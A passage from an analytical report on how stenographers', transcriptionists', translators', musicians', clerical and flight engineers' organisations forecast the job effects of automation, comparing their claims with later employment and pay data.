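National figures are harder to use. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 17,700 jobs in 2024, far below any of the industry's estimates for stenographers alone, even though its count includes captioners, voice writers and people who run recording equipment. Nearly all the difference is in freelance and agency work. State and local government accounts for half of the Bureau's total, or about 8,850 jobs, close to the 9,000 court employees Ducker estimated for 2013. But Ducker also estimated that there were about 23,000 freelancers, while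 the Bureau's total leaves fewer than 9,000 jobs outside government. The Bureau may miss people who report part-time, or Ducker's estimate may be much too high.

Data USA's *Court reporters and simultaneous captioners*, which draws on census surveys, gives 28,512 people in 2018 and 23,550 in 2024. These figures come from outside the industry and are close to the forecasts of 27,700 for 2018 and 23,100 for 2023. But they only weakly confirm the forecasts, because they include captioners and other kinds of reporter, and the margin of error for women alone in 2024 is about 3,500.

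The 21 per cent national decline in AAERT's count appears to be California's decline scaled up, so the count does not provide a second check. AAERT's chart shows 29,171 stenographers nationally in 2015 and 22,905 in the latest estimate, compared with 6,960 and 5,465 in California. The national figure is 4.19 times California's at both points and at one in between. In Texas, the only other state on the chart, the number fell by about 8 per cent over the same period. Pohle repeated the 21 per cent figure in the Wall Street Journal as a national estimate.

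Some of AAERT's other evidence may also overstate how hard stenography would be to rescue. It reports that pass rates on state certification tests are typically below 10 per cent, but 52.7 per cent of recent candidates in California passed the skills test. Its estimate that enrolment in stenography programmes fell by 74 per cent, to 790 students, relies on the NCRA's annual school reports, which cover only NCRA-approved programmes. Allie Hall, who runs a training programme, told Pohle that it alone had about 800 students.

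Companies that offer alternatives also spread the figures. U.S. Legal Support's *Debunking 3 Common Misconceptions About the National Court Reporter Shortage* combines Ducker's findings with the institute's 1,120 retirements and 200 entrants to recommend voice writing and digital reporting. It also miscalculates that 2,500 new students with a 10 per cent graduation rate would yield at most 125 reporters, rather than 250.

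### Missing records in California

Nobody measured national demand for stenographers in 2018, so Ducker's forecast of 33,200 cannot be checked directly. The best evidence again comes from California, which Ducker expected to account for 2,320 of the national shortage of 5,500 reporters, more than any other state.

*Shortage of Court Reporters in California* (2026), by the Judicial Council of California, the policy body for the state's courts, reports that the courts held 4,214,365 hearings in family, probate and unlimited civil cases (civil cases above a set value) between April 2023 and March 2026. About 3 million of these hearings, or 71.3 per cent, had no verbatim record. Courts employed 1,101 reporters and needed 458 more, about 29 per cent of the total required. The share of hearings without a record is much larger than the staffing shortfall because courts first assign reporters to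 felony and juvenile cases, where the law requires them.

The figure of 458 comes from a workload formula and, like the pharmacists' forecast, measures need rather than demand. But there is good evidence that courts want more reporters than they can find. Los Angeles has offered new reporters signing bonuses of up to $50,000, and the median cost of salary and benefits for a court-employed reporter is about $205,000 a year.

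Budget cuts are another cause of the missing records. California courts generally provided reporters for civil trials until cuts in the years before 2018 led many to stop. Ducker had already noticed courts dismissing staff reporters and hiring them back as freelancers when needed. Reporters' associations and a union told the California Supreme Court in 2026 that mismanagement and funding choices explained at least part of the shortfall, and that new voice writers and reporters licensed in other states would increase the supply. The courts, which also had a stake because they wanted permission to record, blamed the long decline in licensees. The justices declined to settle the dispute, but neither side denied that many hearings had no record.

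### How the law decided the outcome

Los Angeles had recording equipment in nearly all its courtrooms that could have substituted for the missing reporters, but a state statute allowed its use only in minor criminal cases and lower-value civil cases, and only when no reporter was available. The law prohibited its use in other civil, family and probate cases. The shortage therefore left a domestic violence victim with no transcript for an appeal, even though the courtroom had the equipment to make one.

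States with different laws had different results. Utah almost eliminated court reporters in 2009 and saved $1.3 million a year, according to The Marshall Project. North Dakota ended stenography in 2026, partly because it could not find reporters and partly because of cost. A recording there costs a litigant $10, while a stenographer's transcript could cost hundreds. Courts in such states no longer depend on stenographers, so having fewer of them need not leave records missing. Ducker tried to forecast demand from economic growth, crime and litigation, but demand depended heavily on what legislatures allowed.

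California's recording ban protected stenographers from competition but could not produce more of them. Between September and December 2024, the courts of Los Angeles, Santa Clara and Contra Costa counties authorised recording despite the ban, but only in cases that affected fundamental rights and when no reporter was available. In August 2026, Chief Justice Guerrero wrote for a unanimous court in *Family Violence Appellate Project v. Super. Ct* that judges must provide a verbatim record to litigants who cannot afford a private reporter, using recording when no official reporter is available. She noted that there may be many such litigants. The ruling left the ban in place for everyone else. In *No court reporter?*, Sabalow (2026) called the ruling a blow to court reporters' unions. By November, Los Angeles had made official recordings easier to request, according to Dangelantonio (2026)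 in *LA County courts are making it easier to request recordings of some*.

Ducker was therefore right that alternatives would fill the gap if recruitment did not improve, though recording began to fill it in California's family, probate and larger civil cases only after the 2024 orders. Its demand figure, which assumed that recording would not spread further, was much less realistic than this warning.

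Neither the NCRA nor its rivals foresaw that voice writers, who depend on speech recognition, would become an important source of recruits. Ducker put them at 4 per cent of reporters in 2013 and classed voice writing among the alternatives that might take stenographers' jobs. Voice writers made up 48.1 per cent of the reporters California courts hired between January 2023 and March 2026. The NCRA calls automated transcription of courtroom speech untrustworthy, and told Pohle about a poor transcript from a backup recording system at a 2023 murder trial, but that example is three years old and the software has improved since.

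### When opponents agree

Stenographers and digital reporters compete for the same work, so they seem to gain from opposite beliefs about the supply of stenographers. Yet both forecast that it will shrink. Self-interest therefore seems unlikely to explain their agreement, which should count for more than either group's word alone.

But in 2014 both sides stood to gain from forecasting a shortage. The NCRA could attract students with the promise of secure jobs, and supporters of digital reporting could argue for access to courtrooms. The two sides also relied on the same data, and Cudahy had worked for both, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond what Ducker's interviewees believed.

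Stenographers' concessions after their interests changed are better evidence. In 2022 Dibble had strong reason to deny the shortage, but she told Lerner that some regions, particularly in states with strict certification, had too few reporters. Christopher Day, a New York stenographer who accused Cudahy of exaggerating, also accepted that there was a shortage. Because these admissions could harm the stenographers' own side, they support the claim that a shortage existed, but they don't establish its size. Day objected that the institute's figures implied that 16 per cent of stenographers' jobs were going uncovered, which he said was happening nowhere in the country.

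To address the shortage, the NCRA favoured recruitment and easier entry to the profession, while AAERT's *Executive Summary* (2025) called for changes to the rules that restrict digital reporting. Each side recommended the remedy that would bring work to its own members. California's courts now pay bonuses to attract reporters and record some of the hearings they still cannot staff.

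## Medical transcriptionists and translators: public reassurances

The stenographers' association publicised a shortage of workers, but the associations for medical transcriptionists and translators had to respond to software that could do the central task of their members' jobs. They mostly told members and customers that the job would change but that people would go on doing it. They said this in interviews, speeches and position papers, and hardly ever gave a number or a date.

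### Transcriptionists become editors

In 2001, Claudia Tessier forecast that transcriptionists would edit drafts written by software. *Technology will increase value of transcriptionists* quotes her saying that the profession was "definitely going to change", and she expected the change to become more dramatic. It was the magazine that wrote that transcriptionists might find their roles "stronger than ever". Tessier did give reasons to expect plenty of work. Health professionals other than doctors were starting to dictate their notes, and even records filled in by touch screen needed some free text. She also thought that doctors should not edit their own dictation, because few of them wanted to or could do it well.

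Six years later, for *Gauging Transcription's Temperature* in the trade magazine *For The Record*, Hess (2007) interviewed Kulmeet Singh of Nuance, which sells speech recognition software, and Kim Buchanan of Tessier's association, by then renamed the Association for Healthcare Documentation Integrity (AHDI). Singh said the software raised a transcriptionist's output by 50 to 150 per cent, and pointed out that if output doubled and the volume of work stayed the same, hospitals would need half as many transcriptionists. Buchanan had been hearing for 15 years that speech recognition would eliminate the job and still did not believe it. Buchanan saw a growing need for editors and expected dictation to increase as hospitals adopted electronic records.

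Singh expected the volume of documentation to rise and thought that good editors were already scarce. He did not forecast that half the jobs would go. Buchanan also saw a shortage, because the average transcriptionist was in her fifties and few young people were joining. A shortage was useful to both sides, since Nuance could offer its software, combined with workers abroad, as the remedy, and AHDI could argue that its members' skills deserved more respect. As with the court reporters, the agreement of two opponents was therefore weaker evidence than it looked.

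The third interviewee, Kathryn Hill, checked transcription quality for a hospital group. She welcomed a job that used "the brain" more than "the fingers", but noticed employers starting to pay less for an edited line than for a typed one. Singh thought customers should get these savings and suggested that transcription companies promise hospitals price cuts of at least 5 to 10 per cent a year. Over five years, cuts of that size would lower the price of a line by 23 to 41 per cent.

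AHDI knew that editors of speech recognition drafts earned less per line. According to Speech Technology's *Medical Transcriptionists Take Their Case to Washington*, AHDI and the Medical Transcription Industry Association, which represented transcription companies, lobbied Congress with a report they had commissioned from Bentley College. The researchers called speech recognition "only a transcription tool and not a transcription replacement". They acknowledged the lower rate but expected editors to make up the difference by working faster. The associations' chief executive asked legislators to help with "pending workforce shortages".

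The same two associations set up a task force on speech recognition, which also included software suppliers, hospitals and clinicians. Hurley (2009), in *Speech Recognition*, reported the task force's view that human editors remained important but that not every transcriptionist made a good one. Editors have to find mistakes in fluent text, where they are easy to miss, and some very skilled typists grew frustrated or never became faster. This finding was awkward for the associations, which were telling typists they had a future as editors.

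### Why the editing jobs shrank

The table gives the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 1999 and the figures and projections from the 2012 and current editions of its careers handbook.

| Year | Jobs | Median hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Close to 100,000, without the self-employed | $11.67 |
| 2010 | 95,100 | $15.82 |
| 2020, as projected | 100,700 | no projection |
| 2025 | 42,000 | $19.43 |

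The Bureau expected the number of medical transcriptionist jobs to grow by 6 per cent between 2010 and 2020. By 2025 it had fallen 56 per cent below its 2010 level. The Bureau had nothing to gain from reassuring transcriptionists, so a forecast can be this wrong even when the forecaster has no stake in the outcome. Singh's calculation came much closer, although the number of jobs had barely changed by 2010.

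Some transcription companies used the Bureau's later projections to reassure people. *Evolve or Be Left Behind* (Chapman, 2016) quoted Bob McClelland, a transcription company's chief operating officer, who urged transcriptionists not to give up because the official forecast was "only a 3% decline" by 2024. Chris Foley, who ran another company, said that the need for people in the process "will never change". Brandy Ziesemer, who managed a health information programme at a Florida college, reported that the share of the college's transcription graduates who found work straight away had dropped from 100 to 50 per cent around 2011, and that the college had closed the course. Buchanan and Singh had both described a shortage only four years earlier. Ziesemer's evidence covers one college, but Ziesemer no longer had students to recruit for the course, while McClelland and Foley still needed staff.

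The editing job Tessier predicted did appear, but hospitals then found a way to do without it. In back-end recognition, software drafts the report and a transcriptionist corrects it. In front-end recognition, the text appears as the doctor speaks, and the doctor corrects it. Tessier's forecast depended on hospitals preferring the back-end method. She may well have been right that doctors make poor editors, but they only had to edit well enough to justify saving a transcriptionist's pay. Singh had said in 2007 that Nuance was a "big believer" in having doctors edit their own reports, because the savings would be immense. By 2016 Chris Hopkins, an executive at a third transcription company, was blaming front-end recognition for the fall in demand. The Bureau now gives the same reason, along with the higher output of the remaining transcriptionists.

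Some of the work that transcriptionists lost went to other people rather than to software. By 2016 many doctors were hiring medical scribes, who follow them and type notes into the patient's record. Buchanan estimated in 2007 that 5 to 10 per cent of outsourced transcription was going overseas. Nobody seems to have worked out how many jobs were lost to each cause.

Bentley's forecast about pay held for a time. From 1999 to 2010 median hourly pay rose by 36 per cent, a little faster than consumer prices. From 2010 to 2025 it rose by 23 per cent, while prices rose by about 47 per cent. Transcriptionists who work for hospitals now earn a median of $46,750 a year, but those in administrative and support services, which include transcription companies, earn $33,280.

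### Translators: from scorn to reassurance

Translators had much longer to form a view. Hutchins (2001), in *Machine translation and human translation*, found that since the 1950s they had regarded the technology with either scorn or fear. In 1951 J. E. Holmström told Unesco that a machine's literary style would be "atrocious", three years before anyone demonstrated a working system. Many researchers in the 1960s thought translators would inevitably lose their jobs. In 1966 a committee set up by the researchers' American sponsors found no system that could produce good translations automatically, and little prospect of one. The scornful translators' forecast was more accurate than the researchers' for several decades, although they had no evidence for it.

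Hutchins, a historian of machine translation, expected people to use free online translation mostly for texts that nobody would have paid a person to translate. He also expected the public to learn from its poor quality what professionals add. He therefore predicted that automation would bring translators "even greater business" and much better working conditions.

In August 2011 about 700 translators and interpreters met in San Francisco for the world congress of the International Federation of Translators (FIT), the umbrella body for national associations. The translator Jost Zetzsche told them that tools would not replace translators, "but translators with tools will", as Beijing Review reported. Langlotz made the same claim about radiologists who use AI. Translators' discussions among themselves were less confident. *Machine Translation* (2013) appeared in The ATA Chronicle, the members'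 magazine of the American Translators Association (ATA). In it, a colleague of Zetzsche's wrote that "we are feeling squeezed on price" and that translators would adopt technology as far as it helped them keep up their income.

In a paper on machine translation, FIT argued that machines were unlikely to replace translators completely in the foreseeable future. It accepted that machines could handle repetitive texts and texts that did not need to be accurate, but expected "plenty of work" to remain, especially on legal, medical, marketing and confidential documents. FIT's *Position and Discussion Papers* dates the paper to August 2016, with an update in August 2019. The copy cited here is undated but mentions only the older rule-based and statistical systems, so it probably has the 2016 wording.

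Cornelius (2016), in *Potential impact of QT21*, stated FIT's position more boldly that November, predicting "more than enough well-paid work" for translators who did not feel threatened by machines and could advise others on using them. Cornelius argued that the growing volume of translation would mean more work for everyone. FIT also had a less obvious stake in machine translation, as a partner in QT21, an EU-funded project to improve it. FIT planned to recruit translators to mark the software's errors for the project. One of QT21's aims was to test neural networks, which were about to make machine translation much better.

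FIT gave a more mixed picture in an April 2017 paper on the future of the profession. It saw "strong downward pressure on rates" even though the volume of work was growing, and advised translators to charge by the hour or by the project. It also predicted that professionals would not simply become post-editors, who correct machine translations.

The American Translators Association's *ATA Position Paper on Machine Translation* (August 2018) said its members' attitude to the software had moved from "amusement and mockery" to fear, and then to acceptance of it as a useful tool. The ATA told customers who needed reliable and secure translations never to use the software without a professional, and argued that computers understand neither the original text nor the translation. But customers pay for a usable text, and many would accept one from a machine that didn't understand it.

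FIT's later papers contain more warnings. In 2024 it opposed replacing interpreters with unsupervised AI and noted that governments and other organisations were tempted to do this. In June 2025 it revisited its 2019 paper because large language models, the technology behind chatbots, had changed the field so much. That month it also published a paper on threats to translators' mental health. MultiLingual's *Translator and Interpreter Associations Warn Against Overly Relying on AI* reports that French and British associations have issued similar warnings, and connects them with surveys in which translators report worse quality and working conditions.

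### Growth that hid a loss

For years the job figures seemed to support the associations. The number of American translators and interpreters grew by 49.4 per cent between 2008 and 2018, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures cited by Michigan Public (2024), even though free translation was available on smartphones.

Yet Llanos-Paredes and Frey estimated that by 2023 there were about 28,000 fewer translator jobs than there would have been without the software. This is compatible with the occupation's growth. In an invented example, the number of translators rises by 44 per cent, from 50,000 in 2010 to 72,000 in 2023, but would have reached 100,000 without the software, 28,000 more.

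Their estimate comes from comparing local labour markets, where something else, such as a change in trade or population, could both increase the use of Google Translate and reduce the hiring of translators. The economists therefore used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects how much people use the software but should not affect translators' jobs in any other way. They also ran placebo tests, which repeat the analysis where the software should have had no effect. The estimate held up in both. The software also reduced employers' demand for staff who spoke Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French or German.

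Frey reports that revenue in the American translation industry rose from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021, an increase of about 10 per cent. Consumer prices rose by about 18 per cent over the same period, so unless the revenue figures already allow for inflation, the pie that Cornelius described was shrinking in real terms. If the volume of translation grew as fast as FIT believed, the price per word must have dropped sharply.

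According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* (2026), the number of American translators and interpreters has fallen markedly in the past five years, after growth nearly stopped around 2010. Their share of all US employment is almost 20 per cent below its peak. The slowdown around 2010 is hard to reconcile with growth of 49.4 per cent between 2008 and 2018. The two counts probably cover different people, since the newspaper's figures leave out freelancers, who do most translation.

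Pay comparisons also depend on which average is used. The newspaper found that typical translators' wages are now consistently below the average for the whole economy, for the first time. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports a 2025 median wage of $60,170 for interpreters and translators, compared with $50,980 for all workers. Both can be true if the newspaper used the mean wage, which very high earners pull up. An association could fairly say that salaried translators still earn more than most workers, although their advantage has shrunk.

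Freelancers have lost more. The Financial Times reports that new translation projects on the main online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?* reports an earlier drop on one large platform. After Google switched to neural translation, jobs in the languages it covered fell considerably, and standardised work was affected more than creative work. This is consistent with FIT's view that demanding texts would be safer. But *AI and jobs*, a review published in 2025, reports that the better freelancers in the occupations most exposed to generative AI were affected too, although the effect was not always statistically significant. Online platforms also cover only a small part of the labour market.

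The number of staff translators has also fallen. The European Commission employed about 1,750 translators in 2015 and about 1,560 by the time of Rossi and Chevrot (2019), while its output passed two million pages a year. The Commission had been ordered to cut translation costs, so budget pressure was at least one cause of the decline.

### Which translators had the tools

Zetzsche's prediction about translators with tools may have come true, but translators who used them were not always better off. An earlier tool, translation memory, stores past translations so that a translator can reuse them. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) describes how agencies and their clients used it to justify paying translators a discounted rate for new sentences that partly matched stored ones. The tool made translators faster, but their customers took much of the gain.

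The same thing happened on a larger scale with post-editing. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, told the Financial Times that one agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it moved to post-editing. To earn the same per hour, a subtitler would have to work more than three times as fast. Another translator said the rate per word for legal, financial and academic texts had been cut by about half. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese, found careful post-editing two or three times harder than translating from scratch.

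FIT (2021) had argued that thorough post-editing takes more skill than translation, but agencies paid less for it. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests this is because a company that regards the machine's version as nearly finished can describe the human work as "fixing" and give it to cheaper workers. The Financial Times found that many experienced translators were refusing post-editing and leaving, and that people with less skill and experience were replacing them. As Zetzsche had said, translators who used tools were replacing those who didn't, but the newcomers were often less accomplished and earned less.

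The slogan also leaves out customers who use the tool without a translator. More companies are beginning to drop post-editing because they are satisfied with the machine translation. In transcription, editors likewise replaced typists, and then doctors took over the editing.

### The case for the associations

The associations have a reasonable defence. FIT never promised that the number of translators would hold up, and ten years later machines have still not completely replaced them. FIT also identified the texts that machines would take over first. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes a market splitting much as FIT's advice assumed, with cheaper work under threat, continued demand for excellent translators, and a growing range of technical jobs for linguists. FIT's 2017 paper also reported falling rates, which students considering the profession would not have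 welcomed.

An association also has a different purpose from a statistical agency, because its members already do the work and mostly want to know what to learn next. "Learn to edit" was good advice for a transcriptionist in 2001, however many transcription jobs were going to remain. Buchanan's doubts in 2007 were no more mistaken than the projection that the Bureau's professional forecasters made from national data five years later.

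The defence is weaker for people deciding whether to enter the occupation. A student choosing a course in 2007 needed to know how many editors hospitals would employ by the time she was 40, and what they would pay. AHDI's reassurance about editing described the work but not the number of jobs or the pay. Cornelius, speaking for FIT, said that the remaining translation work would pay well, though FIT's position paper did not.

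### Why "the role will change" is hard to prove wrong

In 2001, someone could have predicted that transcriptionists would become editors whether they expected the number of transcriptionists to double or halve. The prediction was useful for planning training courses, but it didn't indicate which would happen. The word "role" also doesn't indicate how many people are involved. A role survives as long as somebody performs it, so Foley's claim about the need for people would be as true with 4,000 transcriptionists as with 42,000. FIT's word "completely" has the same effect, because one remaining translator would make its forecast correct.

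Many reassurances also depend on the worker's attitude. Cornelius promised work to translators who did not feel threatened, and Hopkins told Chapman that transcriptionists would stay relevant if they could "flow with the changes". If such a person loses her job, the forecaster can treat the loss itself as evidence that she failed to adapt. The condition would be fair if the forecaster had defined adapting in advance, for example as completing a particular editing course, and had then compared the people who took the course with those who did not.

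Other statements were instructions, like most of the accountants' insights for 2025. Readers could easily mistake the ATA's rule that nobody should use machine translation for reliable work without a professional for a prediction that companies would keep hiring professionals.

A checkable reassurance would have forecast, for example, transcriptionists' median hourly pay in 2015, adjusted for inflation, as reported by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A few of the reassurances were specific enough to be proved wrong. Bentley's researchers expected faster work to make up for the lower rate per line, but after 2010 hourly pay fell well behind prices. Cornelius expected the remaining work to be well paid, and FIT expected that professionals would not become mere post-editors. By 2026 some subtitlers were doing little besides post-editing, at less than a third of their old rate.

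## Musicians, office workers, flight engineers and printers: union warnings and contract terms

The transcriptionists' and translators' associations mostly told members that their work would survive in another form. Trade unions have more often forecast harm, which can help them in bargaining. Union warnings are often easier to check than reassurances because many included a number or a date. Some unions signed contracts that show what they were willing to give up for protection against a machine.

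### Musicians and the sound film

American musicians at first feared moving pictures, which seemed to offer the public a show without music. They were wrong about silent film, which needed accompaniment. In his *President's Report to Boston Convention* (1930), published in International Musician, Joseph Weber, president of the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), estimated that film had increased the number of musicians in theatres at least tenfold. Leiter (1953), in *The Musicians and Petrillo*, puts the number of theatre musicians at 22,000 in 1926, nearly a fifth of the union's members. They had the union's most secure jobs.

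That August Warner Brothers released a film with recorded music. Weber wrote that sound film came "as a thunderbolt out of a clear sky" and that no one had dreamt of such a setback. According to Leiter, the union's leaders hoped it was a passing fad even after it arrived. The musicians had worried about the technology that created their jobs, but not about sound film, which ended most of them.

Theatres switched to sound quickly because orchestras were expensive. Leiter calculates that 15 players at $60 a week cost a theatre $46,800 a year, while sound equipment for a large cinema cost $13,500 to $15,000. The equipment cost about as much as 15 to 17 weeks of the orchestra's wages. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) counted 1,300 American theatres with sound at the start of 1929 and 13,128 two years later, out of about 22,000.

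| Period | Musicians employed in US theatres | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1926 | 22,000 | Leiter |
| 1928–29 | 19,250 | International Musician |
| 1929–30 | 13,860 | International Musician |
| 1930–31 | 9,795 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 1934 | 4,100 | Leiter |
| 1950 | 4,085 | Leiter |

The figures for 1928 to 1931 come from the union, which taxed theatre musicians' wages to build a defence fund. If more members evaded the tax as times got harder, the figures would overstate the fall. But the New York local's separate figures show a similar proportional drop, from 3,200 to 1,500, over the same years. The Depression also put musicians out of work, but it cannot explain why theatres employed no more of them in 1950 than in 1934.

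The most alarming forecasts appeared in newspapers. *"Talkies" Threaten Cinema Orchestras*, from a New Zealand paper in October 1928, repeated a cabled prediction that sound film would put 50,000 American musicians out of work within two years. American theatres had never employed half that many. In June 1930 *Talkie Victims* reported that most of 140,000 musicians had already lost their jobs, but 140,000 was the AFM's whole membership, and Weber estimated that fewer than half were professionals. Weber's own figures were much more careful. When the union's advertising campaign began, he told TIME for *Weber v. Robots* that 10,000 musicians were out of work. The table implies that theatres had cut about 8,000 jobs between 1926 and 1929–30, and about 12,000 a year later.

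In Britain nobody could check the forecast that two-thirds of cinema musicians would lose their jobs. Margaret Bondfield, the Minister of Labour, told Parliament that 4,478 people were registered as unemployed musicians, but that she had no information on how many had lost their work to sound film (UK Parliament, 1931).

### A campaign that forecast its own success

Weber refused to call a strike. He argued that studios needed only a few players and could hire them away from the union on generous annual contracts, that the courts might intervene, and that no union could stop a development that millions of people liked. The St Louis local accused him of lacking courage, so he had a personal reason to insist that a strike would fail. But this was an unwelcome message for members who had lost their jobs, and it was consistent with what happened in theatres. Leiter reports that by 1931 Weber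 admitted that musicians could no longer close a single theatre by walking out.

Instead the union appealed to audiences. By June 1930 it had spent about $425,000 on advertisements in 798 newspapers and 24 magazines. Smithsonian Magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots* reprints one in which a robot, a "monstrous offspring of modern industrialism", pushes living music out of the theatre. Readers could cut out a coupon to join the Music Defense League. Weber forecast that their protests would eventually limit job losses and keep theatre music from becoming entirely mechanical.

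More than three million people sent in coupons, and the campaign cost nearly a million dollars over two years, but theatre owners kept dismissing musicians. Leiter thinks the League may have slowed the decline a little. The musicians' New York branch, Local 802 AFM, acknowledges in *Musicians vs. the Talkies* that the campaign had failed by the summer of 1936 and that audiences had embraced sound film. The branch then tried picketing, and 200 members staged a sit-in at a Broadway theatre, but Leiter found no lasting gains.

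Signing a coupon was free, and people who signed could keep buying cinema tickets. Weber treated the signatures as evidence of what audiences would demand, much as the pharmacists' conference used what care patients needed as a guide to what care insurers would buy.

Weber also claimed that recorded music, unlike the motor car, created no new industry. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that recorded music had created jobs for projectionists, because union agreements generally put two licensed operators on a sound projector in place of one man and a boy. Membership of the union for projectionists and stagehands rose from 24,342 in 1926 to about 32,000 in 1931, and its president attributed all the growth to projectionists. That growth of about 7,700 does not support the big cinema chains' claim that the new operators outnumbered the displaced musicians, few of whom could take the new jobs.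 Hollywood studios offered musicians about 200 jobs at $500 a week, but only the best players were good enough for them.

The union itself recovered. According to Leiter, its membership fell from 146,326 in 1929 to 101,111 in 1934 and was rising quickly some years later, helped by the return of legal bars and nightclubs after 1933. Membership is a poor measure of paid work, since so many members had other jobs. But Weber was right to tell the convention that losing the theatres would not destroy the union.

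His successor, James Petrillo, predicted a wider collapse. In 1942 he stopped union members from making records, and in 1943 he told a Senate committee that if they went back to recording on the old terms there would be "no livelihood for the professional musician in two years". NAB (1943), a bulletin of the National Association of Broadcasters, which opposed him, printed the testimony. The ban ended in 1943 and 1944 as record companies, one by one, agreed to pay a small royalty into a union fund that hired musicians for free concerts. Petrillo's forecast was never directly tested, because recording did not resume on the old terms. But the fund was far too small to have supported the profession, so his two-year deadline was almost certainly wrong. The United States still has well over 100,000 jobs for musicians and singers, although its population has nearly tripled since 1930.

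### Word processors in British offices

British white-collar unions forecast job losses while the machines were still rare. In 1979 the clerical union APEX warned that word processors could eliminate about a quarter of a million office jobs by 1983. That year Clive Jenkins, leader of the white-collar union ASTMS, and his colleague Barrie Sherman published *The Collapse of Work*. They expected microelectronics to eliminate around five million British jobs in about 25 years, more than a fifth of the total, and argued for shorter working hours and a new attitude to leisure.

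Jenkins and Sherman were wrong about total employment, though their book seemed right for a few years as unemployment in Britain passed three million in the 1980s. Most of the lost jobs were in manufacturing, which a deep recession had hit hard, and word processors had little to do with the losses. By 2003 more than 28 million people were in work, compared with about 25 million in 1979, and unemployment was about 5 per cent.

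APEX came closer to being right because its forecast was about offices. Britain had roughly four million clerical and secretarial jobs in the early 1980s and about as many twenty years later, so the loss that APEX expected by 1983 did not show up in the total. But the number of typists in Britain did eventually fall, by more than half between 1992 and 2014. The United States had about 900,000 typists in 1983 and now has fewer than 50,000 typists and word processor operators.

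The delay had several causes. In 1979 a word processor cost more than most typists earned in a year, so offices bought them slowly. Once typists could correct a letter without retyping it, managers asked for more drafts, which used up much of the saved time. The steepest job losses came when cheap personal computers and email led managers to type their own letters, as doctors later took over editing from transcriptionists. APEX had expected employers to need fewer typists because each could type faster, but it did not foresee how many managers would stop needing a typist at all.

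As with the court reporters, people who sold the machines and people who feared them could repeat the same exaggerated productivity figures, because sellers wanted to persuade employers and campaigners wanted to alarm workers. *Workers Face Office Automation*, by Science for the People, an American group of radical scientists, cited studies in which word processors made typing 50 to 150 per cent faster, and reported that vendors claimed increases in document production of up to 500 per cent. For a fixed amount of typing, an office with 100 typists would need between 40 and 67 by the studies' figures, but only 17 by the vendors' highest figure.

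People with less at stake were more cautious. *Advances In Automation Prompt Concern Over Increased U.S. Unemployment*, a 1982 report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found forecasts of both more jobs and more unemployment, and said that the long-run probability was unknown. Hunt and Hunt (1986), economists at the W. E. Upjohn Institute, studied thirty years of American clerical employment and found no convincing evidence that it would decline significantly. They thought the gloomier forecasts relied on inflated claims about productivity. Their forecast was more accurate than APEX's for the next few years, but it would have been a poor reason to train as a typist in 1986.

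The warnings about pay and working conditions were more accurate. Science for the People reported that Americans who worked at screens in 1979 earned on average only $7 a week more than ordinary typists, and that some employers had started to pay by the line. Medical transcriptionists and translators later also worked faster without earning much more.

### The third seat in the cockpit

Flight engineers sat behind the two pilots and managed an airliner's engines, fuel and electrical systems. Aircraft makers automated those tasks and designed cockpits for two pilots. In August 1980 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved a new version of the DC-9 for a crew of two, and the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) objected strongly. In March 1981 President Reagan appointed three outsiders to decide whether such aircraft were safe, and they published their findings that July in *Report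 of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981).

ALPA and the Flight Engineers' International Association told the task force that cockpit workload could reach saturation in bad conditions. They considered the automated systems less reliable than manufacturers claimed, and the air traffic environment "hostile". They said a third person could watch for other aircraft and take over some of the work if a pilot collapsed. They argued that this gave an extra margin of safety, not that two-person crews were unsafe. ALPA conceded that the third seat might eventually become unnecessary.

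The unions' critics suspected that the real issue was jobs. McLucas and colleagues thought this unfair, because pilots gain nothing from costs that bankrupt their airline. They defended manufacturers in the same way, since crashes would lose them customers. They noticed that pilots who flew in crews of three tended to doubt that crews of two were as safe, while pilots who flew in crews of two saw no difference, so habit may have shaped the pilots' opinions as much as self-interest did.

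Most of the studies submitted to the task force favoured the side that produced them. Boeing found that two-person jets had the better record. R. K. Hinz of Western Airlines replied that Boeing had chosen which accidents to count in a way that favoured two-person crews, and in his own count he found lower accident rates with three. ALPA analysed pilots' confidential reports and found more altitude errors in two-person cockpits. The FAA found no difference in safety. In a joint paper, ALPA and a European pilots' group said that the figures favoured crews of three but warned against using accident statistics to compare types of aircraft.

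The task force compiled its own data and found that the safety record of two-person crews was at least as good as that of three-person crews. It unanimously concluded that a third crew member would not improve the safety of the new DC-9 or of the Boeing 757, Boeing 767 and Airbus A310, which were then in development. It also reported that American airlines had flown more than four million passenger flights in 1980 without a fatal accident, and that aircraft with two-person crews accounted for 42 per cent of departures.

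A single year without a fatal accident is weak evidence that two-person crews were safe. If an event has not happened in n trials, its true rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95 per cent confidence. Two-person crews made about 1.7 million of the four million flights, so their true rate could have been as high as 1.8 fatal accidents per million flights, which would have been a poor record even by the standards of the time. The task force's comparison over many years was therefore much more informative.

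The unions' implied forecast about jobs came true. The 757 and 767 entered service with two pilots, as did later airliners, and by the late 2000s American passenger airlines had retired almost all their jets with three-person cockpit crews. Flight engineer disappeared as a career at those airlines, though growth in air travel kept demand for pilots rising.

The flight engineers' safety forecast fared badly. The risk of dying on an American airline flight fell by about 80 per cent between 1998 and 2008, while airlines were retiring the last three-person jets. Between February 2009 and January 2025 no American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. By Boeing's worldwide count, the two-pilot 757 and 767 have had fatal accidents far less often than the older three-person 727. The A310 also has two pilots but has a worse record than the 727, so the quality of the airlines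 flying a type matters too.

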